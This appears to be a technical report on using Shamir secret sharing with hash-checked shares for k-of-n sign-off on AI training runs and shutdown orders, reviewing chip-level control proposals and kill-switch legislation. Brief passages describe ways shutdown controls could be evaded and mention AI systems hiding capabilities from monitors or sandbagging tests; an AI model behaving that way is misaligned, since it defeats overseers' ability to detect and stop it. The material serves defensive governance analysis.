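# Whether hash-checked secret sharing can detect a compromised approver in k-of-n sign-off on AI training runs and shutdown orders

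## Threshold approval and the ways an approver can fail

Under k-of-n threshold approval, an action can go ahead if any k of the n designated approvers agree, but not with fewer. Two-person rules for vaults and missile launches are examples where k is 2. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would require threshold approval to start a large training run or to order a system shut down. The approvers could be individuals or whole institutions.

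A written k-of-n rule is only as reliable as whoever counts the approvals. With secret sharing, nobody has to count them. Someone splits a secret number into n pieces, called shares, so that any k of them can reconstruct it. If the machines won't start without that number, or something that only that number can produce, then k−1 approvers cannot start them.

That establishes how many approvers took part, but not whether they should have. This report counts an approver as compromised if they take a bribe, give in to a threat, act out of disloyalty, believe a false description of the request, or lose control of a share to someone else. Whether cryptography can detect any of these failures depends on exactly what it checks.

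### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open and no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. They need that many locks because there are 462 ways to pick five people out of eleven, and each group of five must face a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can.

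Shamir replaced the padlocks with a curve. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general k points with different x-values fix exactly one polynomial of degree k−1 or lower. The dealer, meaning whoever creates the secret and issues the shares, uses the secret s as the constant term and picks the other k−1 coefficients at random:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Approver 1 gets f(1), approver 2 gets f(2), and so on. Nobody gets the secret, f(0). Anyone who collects k shares can find the one polynomial that passes through them and evaluate it at zero, a procedure called interpolation. George Blakley published a different scheme the same year, in which the shares are planes (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and the secret lies at the point where they cross.

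*S3CDM* (Chum, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the dealer sends each share privately and then discards the secret and every share. The dealer should then hold nothing that can be stolen. In that paper, the dealer also reconstructs the secret later. For sign-off on AI systems, it is safer to treat reconstruction as a separate role, because the body that sets up the scheme need not be the one that runs it. The combiner is whoever collects the submitted shares and reconstructs the secret.

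To be secure, the scheme must also do all its arithmetic modulo a prime number p that is larger than both the secret and n. This means dividing the result of every calculation by p and keeping only the remainder, which prevents the hints that ordinary arithmetic would leak about the secret, such as whether it is odd or even.

### Three of five, worked through

Take five approvers and a threshold of three. The secret is 7, the prime is 17, and the dealer's two random coefficients happen to be 3 and 5:

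f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

For approver 2 the sum is 7 + 6 + 20 = 33, which leaves 16 after division by 17. The full set of shares is:

| Approver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

To recover the secret, the combiner multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results. The weights depend only on which approvers turned up. For approver i, the weight is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other participants j. With approvers 1, 2 and 3 present, approver 1's weight is 2/(2−1) × 3/(3−1) = 3, and the other two weights come out as −3 and 1. So:

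3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7

Any other three approvers would get the same result. For example, approvers 3, 4 and 5 have weights 10, −15 and 6, which give 100 − 210 + 66 = −44. This equals 7 modulo 17, since −44 + 3 × 17 = 7.

Now suppose that only approvers 1 and 2 conspire. They can fill in their own part of the first sum, 3·15 − 3·16 = −3, so they know that the secret equals approver 3's share minus 3. But approver 3's share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret, so all 17 candidates are as likely as they were before the two combined their shares. Shamir's proof generalizes this by showing that for every candidate secret, exactly one polynomial fits the k−1 known shares. No amount of computing power would help the conspirators narrow down the candidates.

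The proof works only if the random coefficients can be zero. If the dealer used only true parabolas, approvers 1 and 2 could rule out 14 as the secret, because the straight line through their two shares is 14 + x. *Pivot* (2026), which builds a larger protocol on Shamir's shares, therefore allows any degree up to k−1 in its formal statement.

A real system would use a prime dozens of digits long, since anyone can try 17 numbers by hand. The example's 3-of-5 threshold is realistic, though. It satisfies n = 2k−1, which Shamir singled out as a robust way to store a key. If a fire destroys two of the five shares, the remaining three still recover the secret, and a spy who then reads two of those three learns nothing about it.

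### Hash functions and signatures

A hash function turns an input of any length, from a single number to a thousand-page safety report, into a short output of fixed length, called a digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and even the smallest change to the input gives a digest that looks unrelated. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. No one knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same digest, or a way to recover an input from its digest that works better than guessing. A short published digest can therefore identify a long document, or a number that its holder wants to keep private. It does not show whether the contents are true, so a fraudulent safety report can have a valid digest.

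In a digital signature scheme, each signer has a private key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. To sign an order, software computes the order's digest and combines it with the private key to produce a number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the digest, and the check fails if even one character of the order has changed. A valid signature shows only that some person or program with access to the private key signed this exact text, so the key's owner may not have known about the order.

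Signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve quickly, and that assumption became less safe to rely on in 2026. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the US National Security Agency did not specify which systems were affected, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given older signature scheme is among them.

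The safer choice is the set of post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and which the two companies exempted. NIST (2026) remains confident in them and wants organizations to switch faster. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out which signature algorithms to leave and which to adopt. A scheme is not necessarily secure because it is labeled "post-quantum". Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in July an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed with quantum computers in mind, though the attack affects no production system. Shamir's scheme is not exposed to this kind of attack, because its secrecy rests on a counting argument about polynomials, but the cryptographic scheme that the recovered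 secret unlocks usually is.

### What the recovered secret does

The secret is only a number, so the computing cluster has to be designed to depend on it. There are two common ways to do this. In the first, the secret decrypts the credentials the cluster requires before it accepts a large job. In the second, the secret is a private signing key, and the cluster accepts only orders whose signature matches the public key stored in its hardware. The second method suits shutdowns better because the machines are already running and have to recognize a stop order.

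Shamir's own example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key invites abuse, and requiring every executive to approve every check is impractical. Instead, each executive carries a magnetic card holding one share of the key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and then destroys the key. Almost the same design would work for an order to begin a training run.

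The device holds the whole key during each use, so anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy and never need the executives again. Shamir's point that the device holds no secret, and so needs no protection against inspection, is true only between uses. Approvers 1, 2 and 3 can also recover the secret by meeting privately and doing the sum above by hand. Each of them then knows the number 7 and can act alone until somebody changes the secret.

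The company example also allows for rank. Shamir would give the president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one, so the president can sign alone. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026), a signature design that uses Shamir's shares, offers the same option. This is convenient, but compromising the president is then enough to defeat the threshold.

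In the basic scheme, the shares are not tied to the order being approved. Approver 1's share is 15 whether the request is routine or reckless, and three shares produce 7 either way. Any record of what the approvers believed they were approving has to be kept separately.

### Four ways to fail

Shamir considered a disloyal participant, an "unfaithful executive" who would need at least two accomplices to forge the company's signature. This requirement is valuable because it limits the damage one executive can do. But the scheme has no test that would identify the disloyal executive's card, which keeps working.

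Detection depends less on why an approver fails than on what reaches the combiner. A bribed approver, for instance, may send a correct share, a false share or nothing, depending on what the briber wants. There are four cases, based on what the combiner receives. In each case, suppose that approvers 1 and 2 have sent their correct shares, 15 and 16, and that approver 3 fails.

**An invalid share.** Approver 3 submits a number that differs from the one the dealer issued, say 12 instead of 10. The combiner computes 3·15 − 3·16 + 12 = 9, which does not open the lock. With only three shares, the combiner cannot tell that any share is false until the lock fails to open, and even then it cannot tell which one. A combiner with some record of the issued shares, such as their digests, can do better. If the combiner announces its result, approver 3, who knows the false share was 2 too high, can subtract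 2 and be the only one who has the secret.

In an **unwarranted approval**, approver 3 sends 10, the correct share, in support of a decision that a competent, honest reviewer would have refused. The approver may have been bribed, or may have believed in good faith a request that described a small experiment when the actual job was a hundred times larger. Coercion also counts, as long as the approver is the one who sends the share.

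**A genuine share used by a thief.** Somebody has copied the card, or broken into the computer that stores the share, and sends 10 in approver 3's name. Approver 3 has made no decision and may not know that one was needed. Shamir's partial remedy is for the dealer to issue new shares from a new random polynomial with the same constant term. Shares from different sets do not combine, so if the dealer issues a new set every year, a thief who steals one share a year never has three that work together. The thief can still use a stolen share until the next set is issued.

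If Approver 3 withholds a share, Approver 4 or 5 can supply one instead, so an order fails only if at least three of the five approvers withhold theirs. An approver's silence might be due to sabotage, a lost card, a hospital stay, or a conscientious refusal, which the arrangement exists to permit.

| Failure | What arrives from approver 3 | What the combiner gets | Innocent conduct that looks the same |
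|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid share | 12 | 9, which opens nothing | An honest approver with a damaged card |
| Genuine share for a bad order | 10 | 7, and the order takes effect | Approval of a sound order |
| Genuine share used by a thief | 10 | 7, and the order takes effect | Approval by the rightful holder |
| Withheld share | Nothing | No result until approver 4 or 5 sends a share | Refusal of a bad order, illness, a lost card |

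The failure to worry about depends on whether the order is to start a training run or to shut a system down, and a detector that works well for one may be useless for the other. Someone who wants to start a forbidden training run needs three working shares, and will get them by corrupting approvers or stealing from them. Blocking a shutdown requires three of the five approvers to stay silent, or enough false shares to delay the combiner in finding a valid set while the system keeps running.

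A wrong number reaches the combiner only in the first case. In the second and third, the combiner receives exactly what an honest approver would have sent, and in the fourth it receives nothing to examine. Every scheme for checking shares should therefore be judged by which of these four cases it can distinguish from honest conduct.

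## Proposals for shared control of training runs and shutdowns

Researchers have described AI chips that would need signatures from several parties to start a large training run or to keep working. Legislators and state officials have instead proposed emergency powers to shut AI systems down. The main federal bill gives that decision to one official, and California's latest recommendations give it to "the state".

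### Starting a training run

The idea of shared control is older than the current debate about AI chips. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on catastrophic risks from AI, called it "shareable execution control". Its simplest example is a computer system that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. Another is a hypothetical pair of institutes that give each other some control over their use of a technology, which would make it harder for either to race ahead.

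In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) applied shared control to the chips that train large models. The chips would process a workload only after every designated party had signed it. Each party would sign with its own private key in this multisignature scheme, whereas the executives in Shamir's company hold pieces of a single key. Signatories could include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper compares the arrangement to permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons that only several authorized people together can open.

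Sastry and colleagues describe the parties' powers as "votes" and "vetoes", but the mechanism provides only vetoes, because k equals n and one missing signature stops a training run. This makes it hard for a lone actor to start something dangerous, but it also lets every signatory block useful research. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge both effects and warn that vetoes have sometimes obstructed the goals they were meant to protect. They call the proposal speculative and think only extreme scenarios may justify it.

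Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies the same mechanism to a proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Member states would first set up a registry of advanced chips and audit it at random. Later they would require hardware features in new chips, possibly including multiparty control. Belfield includes it mainly to counter smuggling, since a stolen chip is useless if nobody will approve its workloads. The rule is again that all parties must approve, which Belfield describes as "akin to distributing a veto". Belfield also co-wrote the report by Sastry and colleagues, so this proposal is not an independent endorsement of the mechanism.

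*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design with a wider choice of thresholds. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read all the data and instructions going in and out. That processor can require an operating license, a signed permission that may expire after a set time. It could require a license only for very large training runs or for any use of the chip, and it could also require a signature for one specific run.

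The license might need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. If any one signature is enough, a compromised government can license a forbidden run by itself. If all must sign, it can't do that, but it can block every legitimate run. A majority rule prevents both, as long as most of the governments are uncompromised. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a list of computations that the chips would allow without a license, to limit the licensing authority's power over the chips' owners.

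Another approach is to divide the ability to run the model among several parties, instead of restricting access to a complete model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research gaps, describes splitting a model into parts so that the parties must cooperate to use it. Cryptographic methods that let several parties compute on data without revealing it to each other might achieve something similar. The survey found little earlier work on model splitting for this purpose and called for demonstrations.

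### How close multiparty control is to working

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" down to "speculative". Multiparty control of training runs came out as speculative, which on this scale means a concept without a clear path to implementation. Ansari found no prototype and listed several unanswered questions:

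- how to manage the signing keys
- what to do when a signatory does not respond
- who chooses the signatories
- how much delay the approvals would add

An unresponsive approver is a serious problem for any rule that requires everyone to sign, because no one else can sign in their place. Designers could set a deadline, but they would then have to decide whether silence counts as consent or refusal. Treating it as consent lets an attacker bypass an honest approver by keeping them offline until the deadline passes, while under the other rule one approver's illness can block the run. Setting k below n avoids this choice as long as enough approvers are available.

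Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and took the more conservative view where sources disagreed. A "speculative" rating is therefore only weak evidence that nobody could build a working design, though it is good evidence that nobody has published one. Software that waits for several signatures is already common, for example in cryptocurrency wallets. It is hard to make thousands of chips enforce the rule when their owner physically possesses them and may want to cheat.

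Multiparty control will take time to become widespread. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their enclosure is feasible, but they expect that reaching a very high standard of physical security will take several years. On-chip metering is a related technology that counts a chip's calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. If multiparty control took as long and chipmakers started now, it would not be widespread until about 2032 at the earliest.

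### Stopping chips that are already running

A chip's owner may not want it to receive a shutdown order. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block any stop signal. However, the owner cannot forge a signed permission to continue. A reliable remote off-switch therefore has to work like a dead man's switch, shutting the chip down when signed permissions stop arriving.

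Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a design of this kind. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block controls some simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and every block follows the same procedure:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero. The allowance is the number of further operations that the block will permit.
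2. The block generates a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once, and the chip sends it to the authorizer, probably through the owner.
3. If the authorizer agrees to continued use, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its circuitry. If the license is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
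5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing its function until another license arrives.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The large number of blocks defends against physical tampering. A fault in any part of the chip can spoil the whole computation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

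Whoever signs the licenses controls the chips, but Petrie leaves the choice of signer out of scope, mentioning only national regulators and treaty members as possibilities. To defend against theft, Petrie describes a threshold scheme in which several independent parties would have to cooperate to use the signing key. To guard against losing the key, Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. These backups can undermine the threshold, since a thief who obtained and decrypted a complete backup would not need the other parties. Splitting the key into Shamir shares would guard against both loss and theft.

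The design is better suited to ending a forbidden project than to halting a dangerous system within minutes. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network failure does not interrupt legitimate work. But an authorizer who refuses to renew a license then has to wait for the existing allowance to run out. The allowance falls only as the chips are used, so an owner could leave them idle but powered on and save the remaining operations for later. Relying on renewal also changes how many people it takes to stop a system.

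Another weakness is that nobody can replace the signature-checking circuit once the chip is made. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip, including some that resist quantum attacks and ideally some that use no cryptography. That advice looks even stronger after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026. Ansari rates embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", one step above multiparty control, because they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype.

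Some designs would halt computation automatically, without an approver's decision. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that includes tamper-proof caps on total computation. A chip halts when it reaches its cap, so there is no approver to bribe at that point. People still have to set the cap, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly. A compromised majority on that panel could do as much damage as a compromised group of approvers.

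### Who could order a shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House on July 23, 2026. It would initially apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, if they make it available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company need not have developed the system. These companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop the system from running, or shut it down entirely.

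Under the bill's emergency provision, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but makes the decision alone. Even together, the two officials cannot block an order or require a shutdown.

The company would then have to carry out the order itself. Refusing could cost it up to $20 million a day, so a company that barely met the revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. The bill does not say which employees may operate the switch or how many must agree, so a company could require three executives to approve or leave the decision to the engineer on duty.

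The bill provides more protection against a wrongful shutdown than against a wrongful failure to act. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, though the request goes to the same Secretary and does not suspend the order. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court, and the Secretary must report each order to Congress. None of these procedures applies if the Secretary has been bribed or deceived into doing nothing.

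California has been developing its own shutdown power. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, led to the appointment of a group of four outside experts. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reported that month that the proposals under consideration included placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and requiring an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models.

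California's recommendations, published on November 18, would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. The announcement does not specify which official would give a shutdown order or how many people would have to agree. It also does not make training runs depend on the testers' sign-off, so the testers would provide evidence rather than act as approvers.

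The recommendations are not law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 23 blog post, listed three California and federal proposals, including these recommendations, and noted that none had been enacted. The AI Kill Switch Act will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

A separate California proposal, a ballot initiative, would create an AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members, according to the Attorney General of California's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office says the commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of an AI system's capabilities. If orders needed a simple majority of all seven members, this would be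 a 4-of-7 rule, but it would rely on officials to count votes rather than on chips to check signatures.

A simple way to tell a threshold from a consultation is to ask whether the action can go ahead when somebody objects.

| Proposal | Who decides | Can one objector stop the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs, Sastry and colleagues and Belfield | All designated parties | Yes |
| Operating licenses, Petrie and colleagues | Any one, a majority or all of a group of governments | Only if all must sign |
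| Federal shutdown orders, AI Kill Switch Act | One Secretary, after consulting two officials | Only if the objector is the Secretary |
| State shutdown orders, Governor of California | "The state" | Not specified |
| Emergency orders from the proposed California commission | Seven members | No, if a simple majority decides |

### What approvers would have to judge

Before a training run, an approver must judge the risk of a system that does not exist yet. Belfield suggests that companies submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans. In time, a regulator might have to approve it. But Belfield notes that people often learn what a system can do only after training it, which is why governments use the amount of computing power as a rough substitute. An honest, competent approver could therefore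 approve a run that turns out badly, so a bad outcome doesn't by itself show that the approval was unwarranted.

The approver also has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Petrie and colleagues imagine licensing a developer that has passed an audit, and their hardware could confirm some technical facts about the training. But they say that designing tests that still work when a developer has trained the model to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem. They also doubt that "safe" can always be defined precisely enough for a device to check. When it can't, the approver has to rely on judgment, and two honest approvers may disagree.

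Approvers need enough information to make good decisions, but companies have reasons to withhold it. Sastry and colleagues warn that details of a training run may be commercially or personally sensitive, so someone has to choose carefully what the approvers see. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In the meantime, whoever prepares the summary for the approvers has considerable influence, because a misleading summary could deceive all of them at once, however many approvals are required.

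Whoever orders a shutdown must judge whether the emergency is real. The AI Kill Switch Act sets measurable thresholds for one kind of covered incident, unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require more interpretation, including an AI system hiding its capabilities or intentions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. The Secretary would have to decide, possibly within hours, whether the evidence showed deliberate concealment or an ordinary malfunction.

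The bill's text is also narrower than its sponsors' description. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the emergency provision requires a determination that an incident has already occurred. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. A Secretary who waited for that report could act more than two weeks late, and acting sooner would require trusting another source.

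## How a hash check finds a false share

Cryptographers took an early interest in invalid shares because a cheater who submits one can become the only person who knows the secret.

### The attack

*How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) showed that one participant in Shamir's scheme can make the others recover a wrong secret while the cheater recovers the right one. The cheater needs to know who else is taking part, but doesn't need to know their shares.

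The false share of 12 in the 3-of-5 example works this way. Approver 3 picks a polynomial that equals zero at the positions of the other two participants, approvers 1 and 2:

Δ(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)

At position 3, Δ equals 2, so approver 3 adds 2 to the correct share. The submitted shares 15, 16 and 12 don't fit the dealer's polynomial, 7 + 3x + 5x². They fit 9 + 6x², so the group recovers 9. Since Δ(0) is also 2, approver 3 subtracts 2 from 9 and gets the dealer's secret, 7. Approvers 1 and 2 have no reason to suspect anything until they try to use the 9.

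Making valid secrets rare doesn't reliably prevent this. If the prime is far larger than the number of valid secrets, a random wrong answer will almost certainly be invalid, and the group will notice, but a cheater can choose the error. Approver 3 could submit 9 instead, which makes the group recover 6, one less than the true secret. Tompa and Woll point out that a secret reduced by one is still valid unless the true secret was zero. *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing* (Cramer, Dodis and colleagues, 2008) traces the problem to the scheme's linearity. The secret is a weighted sum of the shares, so anyone who alters a share knows exactly how much the secret will change.

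How much the cheater gains depends on how the shares are combined. If a sealed signing device combines them and never reveals the recovered key, approver 3 can only make the attempt fail, though that may be the goal of someone trying to delay a shutdown. If the approvers pool their shares in a meeting, approver 3 can combine the others' shares with the true share he withheld to get a working key, while the others get a useless number.

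Tompa and Woll's own repair was to replace the positions 1 to 5 with random ones that each approver keeps private, so the cheater doesn't know where Δ has to be zero. This makes the shares longer. For a 256-bit secret, a threshold of three and a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of deception, their formula requires a prime of about 385 bits. Each share consists of two numbers of that size, so it is about three times as long as the secret.

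The repair reveals that somebody cheated, but the cheater still gets the secret. To prevent that, Tompa and Woll have the dealer hide the real secret at a random place in a sequence of dummies, which the participants reconstruct one at a time. A cheater who submits a false share in a dummy round will almost certainly be detected before the real secret appears. With 100 rounds, the cheater has about a 1% chance of guessing which one holds the real secret.

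### Checking shares against a published list

A hash check stops a false share before the combiner uses it. In the simplest version, from *Secret sharing scheme based on hashing* (2023), the dealer publishes the digest of every share, and anyone can test a share by looking for its digest in the published set. The check is safer if each digest also covers a long random number, called a salt, and the approver's number, which prevents anyone from passing off a copy of a colleague's share as their own.

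The dealer's part comes first:

1. For each approver i, compute the share f(i) and choose a fresh random salt rᵢ.
2. Compute the digest dᵢ = H(i, f(i), rᵢ), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256.
3. Send f(i) and rᵢ privately to approver i, and publish the list d₁ to dₙ.

When approver i later submits a share y and a salt r, the combiner does the following:

4. Compute H(i, y, r) and compare it with dᵢ.
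5. If they match, keep the share. If they differ, discard it and record approver i as the sender.
6. Once k shares have passed, interpolate.

When approver 3 submits 12, the combiner computes H(3, 12, r₃), which doesn't match the published d₃ because d₃ is the digest of 3, 10 and r₃. The combiner therefore rejects the share and never computes the wrong secret, 9, which approver 3 could have corrected to find the real one. It asks approver 4 instead, whose share of 14 passes. The weights for approvers 1, 2 and 4 are 14, −2 and 6, so the sum is 14·15 − 2·16 + 6·14 = 262. Dividing by 17 leaves a remainder of 7, the real secret.

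The approvers should still send their shares to the combiner privately. A cheater who sees two colleagues' shares before submitting anything can combine them with the correct share of 10 and compute the secret. The check would then identify the cheater only after they had learned the secret.

Signatures can replace the list of digests. Tompa and Woll called it "straightforward" for the dealer to sign every share. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020) describes a working example, Sunder, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation built for journalists. Sunder creates a temporary key pair, signs each share with it and checks the signatures at recovery. The combiner then needs one trustworthy public key instead of n trustworthy digests.

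### What the check takes for granted

The hash check works only if the dealer is honest. If the dealer gives approver 3 a false share, 12, and publishes the digest of 12, the share passes the check. Verifiable secret sharing addresses this problem.

The list also has to be the one the dealer published. Anyone who can replace d₃ can get a false share accepted, and anyone who can replace d₁ can make honest approver 1 look like a saboteur. Kacsmar and colleagues, who use a different kind of public check value, suggest storing it on a public blockchain. They think a trusted Twitter account might be enough against a weak adversary, but not against a government.

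In *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, Bellare and Rogaway (2007) analyze a design by Hugo Krawczyk that needs no public location for the list. In its simplest form, every holder keeps a copy of the whole list, and the combiner accepts an entry if more than half of all the holders supply it. Two dishonest approvers out of five can't change the list, but at least three honest ones must take part to establish it. Shamir's precaution of issuing new shares every year complicates this further, because each new set of shares needs a new list. Someone must therefore have the power to replace the old list, which makes that person a target for bribery.

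A cheater could also beat the check by finding a different share and salt with the same digest. For an idealized hash function, Bellare and Rogaway put the chance of success at most at (q + 2n)²/2ʰ⁺¹, where q is the number of digests the attacker computes, n is the number of approvers and h is the digest length in bits. With five approvers, 256-bit digests and 2⁸⁰ attempts (about a trillion trillion), this bound is roughly one in 10²⁹. The usual requirement is collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same digest. Bellare and Rogaway show that a weaker property is enough when the dealer is honest, because the cheater then has to match a digest the dealer has already fixed.

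The check assumes that nobody can guess a share, which is the easiest assumption to get wrong. In the example there are only 17 possible shares, so without salts anyone could hash all 17 for each approver and find every share in 85 attempts. *Secret sharing scheme based on hashing* uses no salt and argues, too optimistically, that digests reveal nothing about the shares because hash functions are one-way.

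A huge prime alone does not fix this. Approvers 1 and 2 already know that the secret is approver 3's share minus 3. If the secret is a six-digit code, they have only a million candidates for that share and can hash each one until one matches d₃. This breaks Shamir's guarantee that k−1 conspirators learn nothing, even with unlimited computing power. Bellare and Rogaway found a leak of this kind in Krawczyk's design. With one form of encryption, someone holding a single share in a 2-of-3 scheme could tell which of two candidate messages the shares protected.

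The salt prevents such guessing only while it stays secret. Websites usually store password salts next to the password digests, but the conspirators could still test their guesses if the salts were stored that way here. Bellare and Rogaway's corrected design keeps the random value inside the share, so the combiner sees it only when the approver submits. A published value that fixes a hidden number so that nobody can change it later is called a commitment.

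A mismatch identifies the approver only if the combiner knows who sent the share. An outsider could send the share 12 under approver 3's name, or a dishonest combiner could invent it and blame approver 3. The combiner therefore has to authenticate each sender, and the approvers need some way to prove what they sent.

### Knowing that somebody cheated and knowing who

*Universal Construction of Cheater-Identifiable Secret Sharing Against Rushing Cheaters* (2017) formally distinguishes detecting that somebody cheated from identifying the cheater. A scheme is cheater-detectable if at least one honest participant will almost certainly notice when false shares arrive. In a cheater-identifiable scheme, reconstruction also produces a list of the cheaters. The strictest version, called agreed identification, requires all honest participants to get the same list.

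Removing an approver on the word of one colleague would be dangerous, so it is important that the panel agrees on whether a share is false. A public digest list makes this easy because everyone who checks the same submission against it gets the same result.

Without digests, the combiner can look for a cheater by collecting more shares than it needs. *Space-efficient Verifiable Secret Sharing Using Polynomial Interpolation* (2014) describes the method, which is to reconstruct the secret from every possible group of k shares and see whether the results agree. Suppose approver 4 submits the correct 14 alongside 15, 16 and the false 12:

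| Approvers in the group | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered secret | 9 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

Something is clearly wrong, but any of the four approvers could be responsible. Adding approver 5's share of 11 shows that approver 3's share is false, because the four groups without approver 3 all give 7, while the six that include approver 3 give six different numbers. In general, identifying cheaters who act independently takes at least k+1 correct shares, and identifying c cheaters who coordinate takes at least k+c.

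### How many false shares each method can handle

McEliece and Sarwate recognized that Shamir's shares have essentially the same structure as a Reed–Solomon code, a standard way of protecting data against transmission errors (*On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes*, 1981). A false share is like a corrupted symbol, so the algorithms that repair damaged data can also recover a secret when some shares are false. *The Detection of Cheaters in Threshold Schemes* (Brickell and Stinson, 1990) summarizes the result as showing that k + 2e participants can recover the correct secret if no more than e of them cheat.

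Suppose that all n approvers submit and that two polynomials each match all but e of the shares. Those polynomials must agree with each other in at least n − 2e places. If n − 2e is at least k, they are the same polynomial, so only one answer is possible. Error correction can therefore repair up to (n − k)/2 false shares, which is one for 3-of-5.

Two coordinated cheaters can make error correction recover the wrong secret and blame an honest approver. Suppose approvers 3 and 4 both add the polynomial Δ from the original attack, which equals 2 at position 3 and 6 at position 4. Approver 3 submits 10 + 2 = 12, and approver 4 submits 14 + 6 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17. The combiner now has 15, 16, 12, 3 and 11, and the first four all lie on 9 + 6x². Error correction therefore recovers 9 and marks approver 5's honest share as the false one. The cheaters can do this without knowing anyone else's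 share.

Cevallos, Fehr and colleagues explain in *Unconditionally-Secure Robust Secret Sharing with Compact Shares* that when n = 2k − 1 and k − 1 shares are false, no algorithm can determine the secret from the shares alone, because they don't contain enough information. The combiner needs something more, such as digests. With digests, it discards 12 and 3, interpolates 15, 16 and 11, and recovers 7. Bellare and Rogaway's analysis allows for up to n − k false shares, the most any method could handle, since k correct shares must remain.

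| Rule | False shares that error correction can repair | False shares that the combiner can discard using digests |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 2 |
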